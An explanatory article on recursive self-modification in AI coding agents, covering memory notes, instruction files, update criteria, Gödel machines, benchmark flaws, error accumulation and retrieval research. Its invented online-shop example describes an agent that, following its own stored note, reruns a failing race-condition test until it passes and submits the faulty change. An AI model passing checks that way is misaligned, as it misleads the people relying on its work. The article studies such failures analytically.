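# Recursive self-modification in AI coding agents: memory, prompts and workflows that rewrite themselves

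## What a self-modifying coding agent is, and how it differs from one-shot code generation

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands, editing code and seeing the results. People use them to fix bugs, add features and maintain software. Many agents start every job from the same state, but some keep notes about earlier jobs, edit their own instructions, save procedures for reuse, or rewrite parts of the program that runs them. Self-modification means that an agent changes its own memory, instructions, skills or software, and that the changes persist and affect its later work.

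A self-modifying coding agent runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. In most of these agents the weights are frozen, meaning that nobody trains the model further while the agent works. The agent therefore has to store whatever it learns on the job outside the model, in text or code that the model is given later.

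### One bug report, three systems

Django, a web framework written in Python, once had a bug in its check on usernames. The check compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so a username ending in a line break was accepted. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, on two lines of one file. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the bug report and the fix, because the bug is part of a well-known test set. It also shows the model Gemini 3 Flash reproducing the fix from the problem's identifier alone, so a real model might not have to work it out. Suppose, though, that three systems are given the report and have never seen it before.

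In one-shot code generation, a user pastes the bug report into a prompt, the model returns code once, and the exchange ends. The model has only its weights and the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. This report names the two classes at fault and suggests the new pattern, so the answer may well be right. But the model has not opened the file or run any tests, which leaves both to the user. Most reports are less specific, and the faulty code can be anywhere in the repository, the project's full collection of files. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the repositories behind such reports at more than 100,000 lines, too much to fit in the context window, so a person or a program has to search for the relevant code.

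A coding agent does the searching itself. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control logic (some sources call it a scaffold). The harness sends the model the bug report and a list of tools, and the model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a command and its arguments, such as a search for `UsernameValidator`. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the context window, and the model produces its next call. After a few rounds, the agent has opened `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` and changed both lines. It tries to run the tests with `pytest`, a common choice for Python projects, but gets an error because Django has its own test script. The agent then finds and runs `tests/runtests.py`, and the tests pass. The agent's trajectory is the record of the whole attempt, including the actions, their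 results and how it ended.

When the session ends, the agent keeps nothing. The next day it gets another real Django bug from the same test set, in which the login code makes an unnecessary database query when the username is missing. The agent finds the file, fixes it, tries `pytest` and hits the same error as the day before. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, calls such agents episodic, meaning that they use feedback to solve the current task but not to change how they approach the next one.

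A self-modifying agent does the same work on the first day, then adds the line "run Django's tests with `tests/runtests.py`" to `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the harness loads at the start of each session. On the second day, that line is already in the context window when the agent starts on the login bug, so it runs the right script on the first try. The model's weights are the same on both days, and only its input text has changed.

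The agent could just as easily have stored a worse lesson. From the username repair, it might infer that `$` is always a mistake and write a rule to replace it with `\Z` everywhere. That rule would be wrong for Django's JavaScript, where `\Z` in an ordinary pattern matches the letter Z. A correct patch and passing tests don't show that the rule is correct. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that a successful patch may leave behind an overgeneralised memory, and that a failed attempt may contain a useful diagnosis.

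Agents don't necessarily outperform simpler systems. Zhou and colleagues mention Agentless, which gets competitive results by following a fixed sequence of steps. It locates a fault, repairs it and validates the repair, without letting the model choose what to do next.

### Changing the program and changing the agent

Code plays two parts here, which makes the subject easy to muddle. The agent's work is code, and so is much of the agent. Zhou and colleagues separate the two with a small notation. They write the agent at round $t$ as

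$$A_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ stands for its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), $H_t$ for its architecture (harness, workflow and the division of labour among several agents) and $\theta_t$ for the model's weights. A skill is a stored procedure that the agent loads when a task seems to call for it, and the workflow fixes the order of steps, the retries and the roles. Their "harness" is narrower than the usual word, covering only the control of a run. In the wider sense, $S_t$ and $H_t$ are both harness.

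Given a task $q$ in a software environment $E$, running the agent yields three things:

$$(z_t, \tau_t, f_t) = \text{Execute}(A_t, q, E)$$

The artifact $z_t$ is the software that comes out, here the two-line patch. The trajectory $\tau_t$ includes the searches and the failed `pytest` command, and the feedback $f_t$ includes the test results. An update mechanism $U$ then proposes a new version of the agent, with a tilde to mark it as only a proposal:

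$$\tilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the proposal is accepted} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the Django case, $U$ is the step that drafts the line about the test script, and acceptance means the line stays in `AGENTS.md`. A proposal can also go back for revision. A check that a proposal must pass before the agent keeps it is called a gate. Many agents have no real gate and keep whatever they write. The index $t$ counts rounds of adaptation rather than tasks, because an agent may change itself in the middle of a task. Live-SWE-agent, one of the systems in the survey, builds new tools for itself while still working on an issue.

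With this in hand Zhou and colleagues set four criteria for a "self-evolving" coding agent:

1. Update target. The change must affect an identifiable part of $A_t$. A better patch changes only $z_t$.
2. Update source. The system must generate the change from its own coding experience and feedback. If a developer types the test command into `AGENTS.md`, the agent gets better but has not modified itself. A person may still review or approve what the agent proposes.
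3. Update reuse. The agent must keep the change and actually use it in later work, whether in the same task or in another.
4. Capability improvement. Reuse must make the agent more capable, more reliable or more efficient than it was before the update, in a comparison under like conditions.

For the last of these they define an expected gain,

$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\left[s(A_{t+1}, q; B) - s(A_t, q; B)\right]$$

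which is the average difference in score $s$ between the new agent and the old one, over tasks $q$ drawn from a distribution $D$, when both have the same budget $B$. The budget matters because an agent that gets more attempts will usually solve more tasks whether or not its notes are any good. The choice of $D$ matters as much. The line about `runtests.py` can help on Django bugs and is useless on other projects, so $\Delta J_t$ may be positive for one set of tasks and zero or negative for another. The tasks should also be held-out tasks, ones that played no part in producing or choosing the change.

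Under the fourth criterion, an agent counts as "self-evolving" only after somebody has measured an improvement, and only for the tasks they measured. An agent that keeps and obeys the bad rule about `\Z` meets the first three criteria and fails the fourth. It has still modified itself, and this is the case to worry about for anyone who has to rely on it. "Self-modification" is therefore the more useful word for the mechanism, whether or not the agent improves.

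### Two cases at the edge

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs without improving itself. Language models propose variants of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the better variants become the starting points for more. After a long run the user may have a much better algorithm, but the next run, on another problem, begins with the same AlphaEvolve. Zhou and colleagues therefore count its search as task solving, since it changes $z_t$ and fails the first criterion. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, reach much the same conclusion about ShinkaEvolve, a related system in which language models mutate scientific or algorithmic code but the improvement engine itself is not the main thing that evolves. The classification depends mainly on what the search changes, so the same search would be a candidate for self-modification if it were applied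 to the prompts or control code of the agent that runs it.

The other case is a note that the agent stores and never reads. Here the target is right, since the note sits in $S_t$, and the source is right too. But retrieval, the step that selects which stored items enter the context window, never picks it. Zhou and colleagues are blunt about this: "storage alone is insufficient". Their notation also shows why. They measure how far an update changes behaviour by

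$$\delta_t(x) = d_{TV}\left(\pi_{A_{t+1}}(\cdot \mid x),\ \pi_{A_t}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where $\pi_A(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible next action when agent $A$ is in situation $x$, and $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the old and new agents give to any set of actions. If the note never reaches the model, the two agents act alike and $\delta_t(x)$ is zero everywhere. It can be zero for a note that the agent does read, if the note recommends what the agent would have done anyway. And a large $\delta_t(x)$ is no proof of benefit, as the rule about `\Z` would change quite a lot of behaviour.

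### What "recursive" adds

Saving one note is self-modification, but it is hardly recursive. Li and colleagues ask for what they call recursive continuation, where the changed agent can serve as the starting point for the next round of changes. The notation already allows for this because $A_t$ is an input to $U$, so the current agent, including its earlier edits, helps produce the next one. They also ask for changes of some substance. They argue that a different number of retries would be weak evidence of an agent redesigning itself, and that a new way of editing files or summarising a long context would be stronger evidence.

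Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, defines the term more strictly, as gains that make a system better at producing further gains. Repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. An agent could add a sound note every day for a year without getting better at writing notes. On Wen's reading of the literature, systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, have improved how they produce later ones, but no study has yet established improvement that reliably accelerates.

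### Agents that edit their surroundings, and AI that trains its successor

"Self-improving AI" often refers instead to AI systems that help build and train the next model. One example is ASI-Evolve, from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, the system varies the design of AI models, their training and their data, runs experiments to see which variant does best, and uses the results to guide the next attempt. It produces a new model with new weights. In the survey's notation, such work modifies or replaces $\theta_t$, whereas an agent that edits its instruction file modifies $S_t$ and leaves $\theta_t$ unchanged.

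The boundary is not entirely strict. ASI-Evolve also turns its experimental results into reusable insights for later rounds, which is a form of memory, and Zhou and colleagues' survey includes weight updates as the third and deepest target. Still, research on coding agents focuses much more on assets and architecture than on weights. Of the 108 methods in the survey, 51 mainly change assets, 43 architecture and 14 weights. For methods dated 2026, the figures are 37, 32 and six.

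*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the model as slower but more stable. A developer can open `AGENTS.md`, read the line about the test script and delete it, which isn't possible with a lesson spread over billions of weights. But frozen weights put some limit on what better notes can achieve.

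### From proof to testing

The idea of a machine that improves on its own design is much older than language models. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good described the consequences of such a machine but gave no algorithm for building it. When researchers built programs that edited their own methods, much of the difficulty was in judging the edits. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could rewrite and test, but, as Ren and colleagues recount, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

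Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the strictest possible answer to the question of which edits to keep: a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber presents this as, in a certain sense, a formal version of Good's remarks. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the starting software itself and a utility function, typically the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

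$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, $T$ the end of the machine's life and $\mu$ the possibly unknown probabilities that govern how the environment reacts. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's software and a proof that running this program now yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Leaving the software as it is would mean continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that rewriting now yields higher utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber can therefore show that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to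 the axioms and the available resources.

A Gödel machine must pass up every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing power would not remove this restriction. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber acknowledges both limits. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. To prove that one line in `AGENTS.md` helps a coding agent, the proof searcher would need axioms for how a model with billions of weights responds to that line, and for which bugs people will report next month.

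So the builders of modern agents test changes instead of proving that they help, and undo the ones that don't. Ren and colleagues trace this approach to Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s on an algorithm that undid self-modifications when they failed to increase the long-run rate of reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, takes its name from the older Gödel machine but replaces the proof with scores on benchmark tasks. A test gives far weaker assurance than a proof because it covers only the cases someone included, and the agent will meet others.

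### The usual tests

Four benchmarks come up again and again in this research.

- SWE-bench Verified measures whether a system can resolve real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. It has 500 problems, and OpenAI, which curated the set, explains that the model gets the report and the old code, while hidden tests check both the fix and whatever worked before.
- SWE-bench Pro measures the same ability on longer jobs. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, drew 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, some of which could take a professional hours or days; the 731 public ones cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's page, CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.
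- Polyglot measures problem solving and file editing on 225 hard exercises in six programming languages. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* notes that a model gets a second attempt, with the test results in view, if its first one fails.
- Terminal-Bench measures how well models work in real command-line environments, in the summary of Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*.

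Scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro need careful interpretation. OpenAI audited 138 Verified problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Every leading model it probed could also reproduce fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks, which suggests that those tasks were in the models' training data. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended Pro instead. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then, leading models' pass rate on Pro's public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

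For self-modification, the change in an agent's score after it modifies itself matters more than the score itself. Broken tasks distort this comparison less, because both versions of the agent face the same ones. But if the agent used those tasks to choose its changes, the comparison is no longer reliable, since the agent may have adapted to the faults.

These benchmarks also ordinarily count tasks solved one by one, so an agent can do well on all four without keeping anything from one problem to the next. To find out whether the line about `runtests.py` was worth keeping, someone has to run the agent with and without it on later Django bugs.

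## What changes when an agent's outputs become its inputs

Comparing an agent with and without one stored line gets harder when the agent keeps writing notes, because each note can affect the work that the next one is based on. An agent that starts every problem afresh has the same chance of solving it whatever the agent did before, so a benchmark can run its problems in any order, or all at once, and average the scores. When notes carry over, the result on the fortieth problem depends on what the agent wrote during the previous thirty-nine.

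### An invented example: the flaky test

Suppose an agent maintains the software of an online shop, and one of the shop's tests sometimes times out because it sends an email through a slow server. The agent runs into this while working on something else, reruns the test until it passes, and stores the note "tests here are flaky, rerun them". A flaky test is one that passes on some runs and fails on others although the code is the same. The note is a fair description of the email test, but its wording covers every test in the project.

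Some weeks later the agent changes how the shop reserves stock and introduces a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap. If two customers buy the last item at the same moment, the program can read the stock count for both before lowering it for either, and sell the item twice. A test for this case fails in about one run out of five. With the note in its context window, the agent reruns the test after a failure. The chance of at least one pass is 96% in two runs and 99.2% in three, so the agent will almost certainly get a pass and submit the change.

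The order in which the agent meets these two problems can affect the habits it develops. If the race condition had come first, the agent might have tracked it down and stored a note to investigate tests that fail now and then. It would then have looked harder at the email test too.

The mistake can also persist after its cause is gone. Somebody may have replaced the slow mail server long before the stock change, so the note would describe a problem that no longer exists. Deleting the note may not undo the mistake either, since the agent may have written other notes based on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that removing an original rule does not by itself remove the stored rules derived from it.

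The fault is also hard to find. When customers complain about the double sale, a developer who opens the trajectory of the stock change will see a test that passed, but the cause is in a different task, weeks earlier. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) contrasts this with retrieval, where a system can often observe whether a stored item helped with the next action. The effect of writing, merging or deleting an item may appear much later, and connecting a late failure to the decision that caused it remains an open problem.

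Even quick feedback can mislead, because an agent usually has several notes in view at once. Some memory systems give each stored item a score and raise it whenever a task that used the item succeeds. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a useless or harmful item can earn a good score simply by being in the context window while other items produce the success. The paper calls this the memory-reward trap. More data does not fix the problem, because more retrievals only give a more precise average of the task scores, which can differ from what the item contributed. The note about flaky tests would score very well under such a scheme, as nearly every task that used it would end with a pass.

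Zhou and colleagues expect tracing to get harder as the agent moves from writing notes to changing deeper parts of itself, such as its control code, because a lesson stored there can influence more decisions.

### A simple model of wrong notes

A simple illustrative model gives some sense of how bad it can get. Its numbers do not come from any experiment.

Let $q$ be the share of wrong notes in memory, and suppose that each new note is wrong with probability

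$$p = a + bq$$

Here $a$ is the chance of a fresh mistake, which the agent would make even with a perfect memory, and $b$ measures how strongly wrong notes lead to more wrong notes. The share stops changing when new notes are wrong exactly as often as the stored ones, so that $q = a + bq$, which gives

$$q = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

Now add a filter that rejects half of the wrong notes and none of the correct ones. Out of every batch, $p/2$ wrong notes and $1-p$ correct ones get through, so the share of wrong notes settles where $q = p/(2-p)$. With $a = 0.05$, the results are:

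| $b$ | Wrong notes without the filter | Wrong notes with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.6% |
| 0.6 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 5.0% |

The agent makes fresh mistakes at the same rate in all three rows, but at $b = 0.9$ nine out of ten wrong notes come from earlier wrong notes, and half of the memory ends up wrong. The filter is mediocre, and at $b = 0$ it cuts the error roughly in half. At $b = 0.9$ it cuts the error to a tenth, because each wrong note it stops would have led to others.

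The share of wrong notes can take a long time to reach these levels. If the agent starts with ten correct notes and never deletes anything, the expected share at $b = 0.9$ is only about 18% when the memory reaches a thousand notes, well below the eventual 50%, so a short trial would miss most of the increase.

Yang and colleagues derive an equivalent formula from a different model, in which memory has a fixed number of slots. Each slot turns from correct to wrong with probability $\gamma$ and from wrong to correct with probability $\lambda$, so the share of wrong slots settles at $\gamma/(\gamma+\lambda)$. This equals $a/(1-b)$ if $\gamma = a$ and $\lambda = 1-a-b$. Their form shows more clearly that the rate of correction matters as much as the rate of new mistakes.

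The model leaves out a great deal. Notes can be partly right, or right until somebody changes the project. Some are used in every task and others never are. A failing test or a reviewer may expose a bad note, and some wrong notes do far more harm than others. The model's filter also keeps every good note, while real filters discard some.

The most doubtful assumption may be that $b$ is constant. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models answer questions from a store of records and write each answer back, with no deletions. The more false records a model retrieved at once, the more likely it was to copy a falsehood. In terms of the simple model, $b$ is low while errors are rare and high once they are common. Most runs therefore ended with the store either largely free of errors or almost entirely false. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, only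 3.6% finished in a middle band that would have held 20.6% if the outcomes had been spread evenly. So an average error rate of 50% across many agents could be correct even if hardly any of them had a rate near 50%.

Chen and colleagues also found a threshold. If the model reads $k$ records at a time, errors spread when the chance of copying one exceeds $1/k$. This rule predicted the direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs on facts from Wikidata. They also tested a filter that admitted new records only if they were consistent with the stored ones. Since the stored ones were mostly false, the filter pushed the stores to about 99% false. These numbers may not carry over to coding agents, because much of the work used made-up facts and the system picked records at random. When it ranked them by similarity instead, the share of runs that ended up almost entirely false shifted by 50 percentage points.

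### Errors within a single long task

This loop can form even without a memory file, because during a long task the context window fills with the model's earlier outputs, including the wrong ones.

If errors were independent, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ would complete $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. It would have even odds of getting through $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy per step stays constant.

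In one experiment, models received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

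This could have been an effect of length alone, since models tend to do worse with more text in front of them. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100, keeping the length the same in each case. With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect, so length had little effect on them. But their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of wrong answers went up. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many errors another error is a likely continuation.

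The effect persisted in larger models but disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to write out their thinking before they answer, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most coding agents now run on models of this kind, so they may be largely free of this narrow form of self-conditioning. For the other models, showing only the most recent turns helped, while asking them to check their earlier answers gave mixed results.

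Adding up numbers is very different from fixing software, and the decay depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of models and found that a written counter, which goes up by one each turn, stayed accurate where the running total had failed. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks covering household tasks, online shopping and general assistance. By their reading, between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that deciding which steps count as mistakes in such runs is a matter of judgement.

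*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studies something closer to what a coding harness does. When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and the error message to the context window so that the model will avoid repeating the call. In six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, this made repetition more likely. When the models had four possible actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then swapped the error message for a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong worked. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again did not, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the failure. The effect may well be weaker in the far larger models that people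 use for serious coding.

Sinha and colleagues could repair a history completely because the wrong totals existed only in the text. A coding agent's mistakes are also in files and databases, where correcting only the history can make later work worse. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues showed this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), using a planning task in which an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid. They froze 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history in different ways, and let another model continue from the same point. When they added a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value, the model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When they instead rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value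 all along, but left the wrong one in the grid, the model got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. The rewritten history also contained the correct value, but it may have led to worse results because the model uses the history to work out what remains to be done, and this one gave it no reason to go back and fix the grid.

The shop therefore needs to fix the code as well as delete the bad note. Otherwise, the code that sells one item twice stays in the repository, and the agent will read it the next time it works on stock.

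### The repository as unintended memory

An agent that keeps no notes can still read the code it wrote earlier, so the repository works as its memory, though nobody designed it as one. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, an analysis of whether such feedback loops level off, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) observe that each new draft replaces the one before, so the agent always builds on its latest version.

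*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to code when an agent has to keep extending its own earlier work. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, and later has to add support for other languages, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes. Each stage starts in a fresh session, and only the working directory carries over. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to build on that design or change it.

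They tracked two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion captures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\sqrt{SLOC(f)}, \qquad \text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

$CC(f)$ is the cyclomatic complexity of a function, which counts the independent paths through it and goes up with every added branch. $SLOC(f)$ is the function's number of lines. Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent gave seven options their own nearly identical branches instead of writing one helper for all of them. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) also says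 that agents add "if" statements to large blocks and avoid changing the existing structure, even when they wrote it themselves.

Code in human projects also degrades, but less. Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories and found average erosion of 0.34, against 0.68 for the agents' code, and verbosity of 0.19 against 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is loose because the agents were building new programs, while many of the repositories were mature. Agents told to avoid bloated code started with cleaner code, but in most cases it then got worse at about the same pace as without those instructions.

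*SlopCodeBench* cannot really settle whether the mess in an agent's code affects its next task. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all tests at 14.8% of the stages, or at 28.1% excluding tests from earlier stages, so old failures clearly lower later results. But the later stages may simply be harder.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, avoided the problem by running every later task twice. They took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, the agent started once from the project developers' code and once from the code it had produced so far. The task, model and hidden tests were the same. Over 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own code, and 14.0 points fewer when all earlier tests also had to pass.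 The gap also grew from the second change to the third. There was no such loss on the first change, where both versions started from identical code.

Almost all of the damage came from faults already in the code. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code failed earlier tests before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. The 1.9% figure is low partly because the agents could not see the hidden tests and nobody had asked them to repair old faults. But the old faults also interfered with the new task. In one project, the agent handled input wrongly in the first change and then reused the same faulty logic in the second. It had solved that second change without trouble when it started from the developers' code.

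When the agent's code did pass all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents then did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', after Pan and colleagues excluded the few tasks that were already solved or could not be checked. The 95% interval, from −0.5 to +6.1, is compatible with no difference. So the ugliness that Orlanski and colleagues measured may hinder the next agent very little, at least over three small changes with a median of 17 lines each. It could matter more over eight large ones. For now the evidence suggests that broken behaviour causes more trouble for the next agent than poor style does.

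Passing tests is no guarantee either, because tests rarely cover everything the next agent might copy. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a repository that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. In small web applications, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbouring code. Security warnings helped but did not stop the copying.

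When Sun and colleagues asked the models to review their own insecure code, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5%. The researchers had planted or selected the existing insecure code, so the experiment covers only one pass through the loop. But an agent's own insecure code would also stay in the repository, where the next session could copy it.

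### Model collapse, and where the comparison breaks down

A well-known loop of this sort occurs in training. When developers train each new model on text generated by the previous one, quality declines and the models lose rare cases and variety. Researchers call this model collapse. Adding the generated text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, can prevent the collapse.

An agent's memory resembles this loop in that the system takes in its own output and needs outside evidence to stay on course. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites Zenil's theoretical argument that language models cannot keep improving indefinitely by training on their own output unless they have a lasting supply of outside signal or a new element in their design. Coding agents get such a signal from their tests. The note in the shop was so harmful because it led the agent to discount the evidence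 that could have corrected it.

But the agent's weights do not change. A collapsed model has lost something from its weights, and its developers have to go back to an older copy or train it again. Emptying an agent's bad memory restores the original agent, although any bad code it has written remains. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that models with false records in memory still have the knowledge to answer correctly but are less likely to do so. With those records still in the store, the chance that at least one of eight answers was right was 38 percentage points higher than the chance that a single answer was right.

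Chance also plays a different role. Training averages over a huge collection of text, whereas an agent reads only a few notes at a time, so a few unlucky ones early on can skew its whole memory. For a related reason, it matters when verified facts are added. Studies of model collapse usually assume that real data are available in every round, but verified facts for an agent's memory are scarcer because somebody has to check them. Chen and colleagues found with all five of their models that the same number of verified records helped more early in a run than late.

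## Memory and retrieval: past work that returns as context

An agent that has fixed five hundred bugs may have notes on all of them, but the context window has room for only a few beside the code. The harness must decide what to keep from each task, in what form, and which items to show the model when the next bug report arrives. It loads instruction files, which the next section covers, in every session, but the rest of an agent's memory has no effect until the harness retrieves it.

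### From a finished task to a stored item

Zhou and colleagues divide each stored item into three parts:

$$m_i = (v_i, e_i, \Omega_i)$$

The first part is the knowledge, the second is the evidence for it, and the third is the conditions under which it applies. For the line about Django's test script, the knowledge is the command, the evidence is the session in which `pytest` failed and the script worked, and the condition is that the agent is working on Django. A system may store all three separately or include the evidence and conditions only in the wording of the knowledge. The online shop's note about flaky tests included no condition.

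An agent can store a trajectory, which is a record of its work on a task, or an abstraction, which is a rule, summary or lesson inferred from one or more trajectories. An abstraction can be false, whereas a trajectory accurately records even the agent's bad decisions. But trajectories are long and full of details that matter only once, while an abstraction may fit in two sentences and apply to other projects.

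*SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that turns records of its past attempts into general lessons. The system records the plan, the action, the resulting state of the repository and the feedback at each step of an attempt. It labels the attempt a success or a failure by checking the patch against the known correct one, and it adds a cause to each failure, such as looking in the wrong place. A separate model call then extracts an "experience" that contains the agent's understanding of the problem and general advice on changing the code, such as adding a warning before removing an old feature so that users have time to adapt.

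To make the experience searchable, the model also writes a label for the type of error, such as `AttributeError`, and a short description of when such errors arise. An embedding model converts the label and description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The experience is indexed by this vector, and a search returns the experience itself to the agent.

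### Finding an item for a new task

When a new issue comes in, SWE-Exp compares its vector $a$ with each stored vector $b$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The system takes the ten closest past issues, and a model picks the one whose experience looks most useful. Another model call rewrites that experience as advice for the present issue, so the agent never reads the original stored text.

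One test issue concerned Django's `TextChoices`, which defines a fixed list of options. Converting an option to a string gave the wrong text. Without a retrieved experience, the agent added a conversion where Django prepares values for the database, which did not resolve the issue. The agent resolved it when given a retrieved experience, by changing how the options themselves convert to strings.

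On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Exp solved 73.0% of the problems with Claude 4 Sonnet, against 70.8% for SWE-Search, the agent it extends. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 42.0% and 35.4%. The first gap is 11 problems out of 500. SWE-Exp also divides the work between a planner and an assistant, so neither gap measures the effect of memory alone. A test that varied only the number of retrieved experiences isolates memory better. In that test, SWE-Exp with DeepSeek-V3 solved 37.8% of the problems with no retrieved experiences (the paper also gives 37.2%) and 42.0% with one.

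Retrieving more experiences did not improve the result, which was 39.8% with two and 39.0% with four. The choice of experience also mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues dropped the model that picks from the ten candidates and relied on similarity alone, the result fell to 38.2%, hardly above the result with no memory. Giving the agent a past issue and its correct patch, instead of the extracted lesson, produced 36.0%. In a smaller test on 75 issues, results improved until the store held about 300 experiences and then changed by only a point or two.

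Even a relevant experience could do harm if the agent relied on it for too long. In an early version, the planner cited past experiences in its instructions and kept following those experiences after it had seen enough of the code to plan better without them. The researchers got the best results by supplying the experience as background that the planner could ignore.

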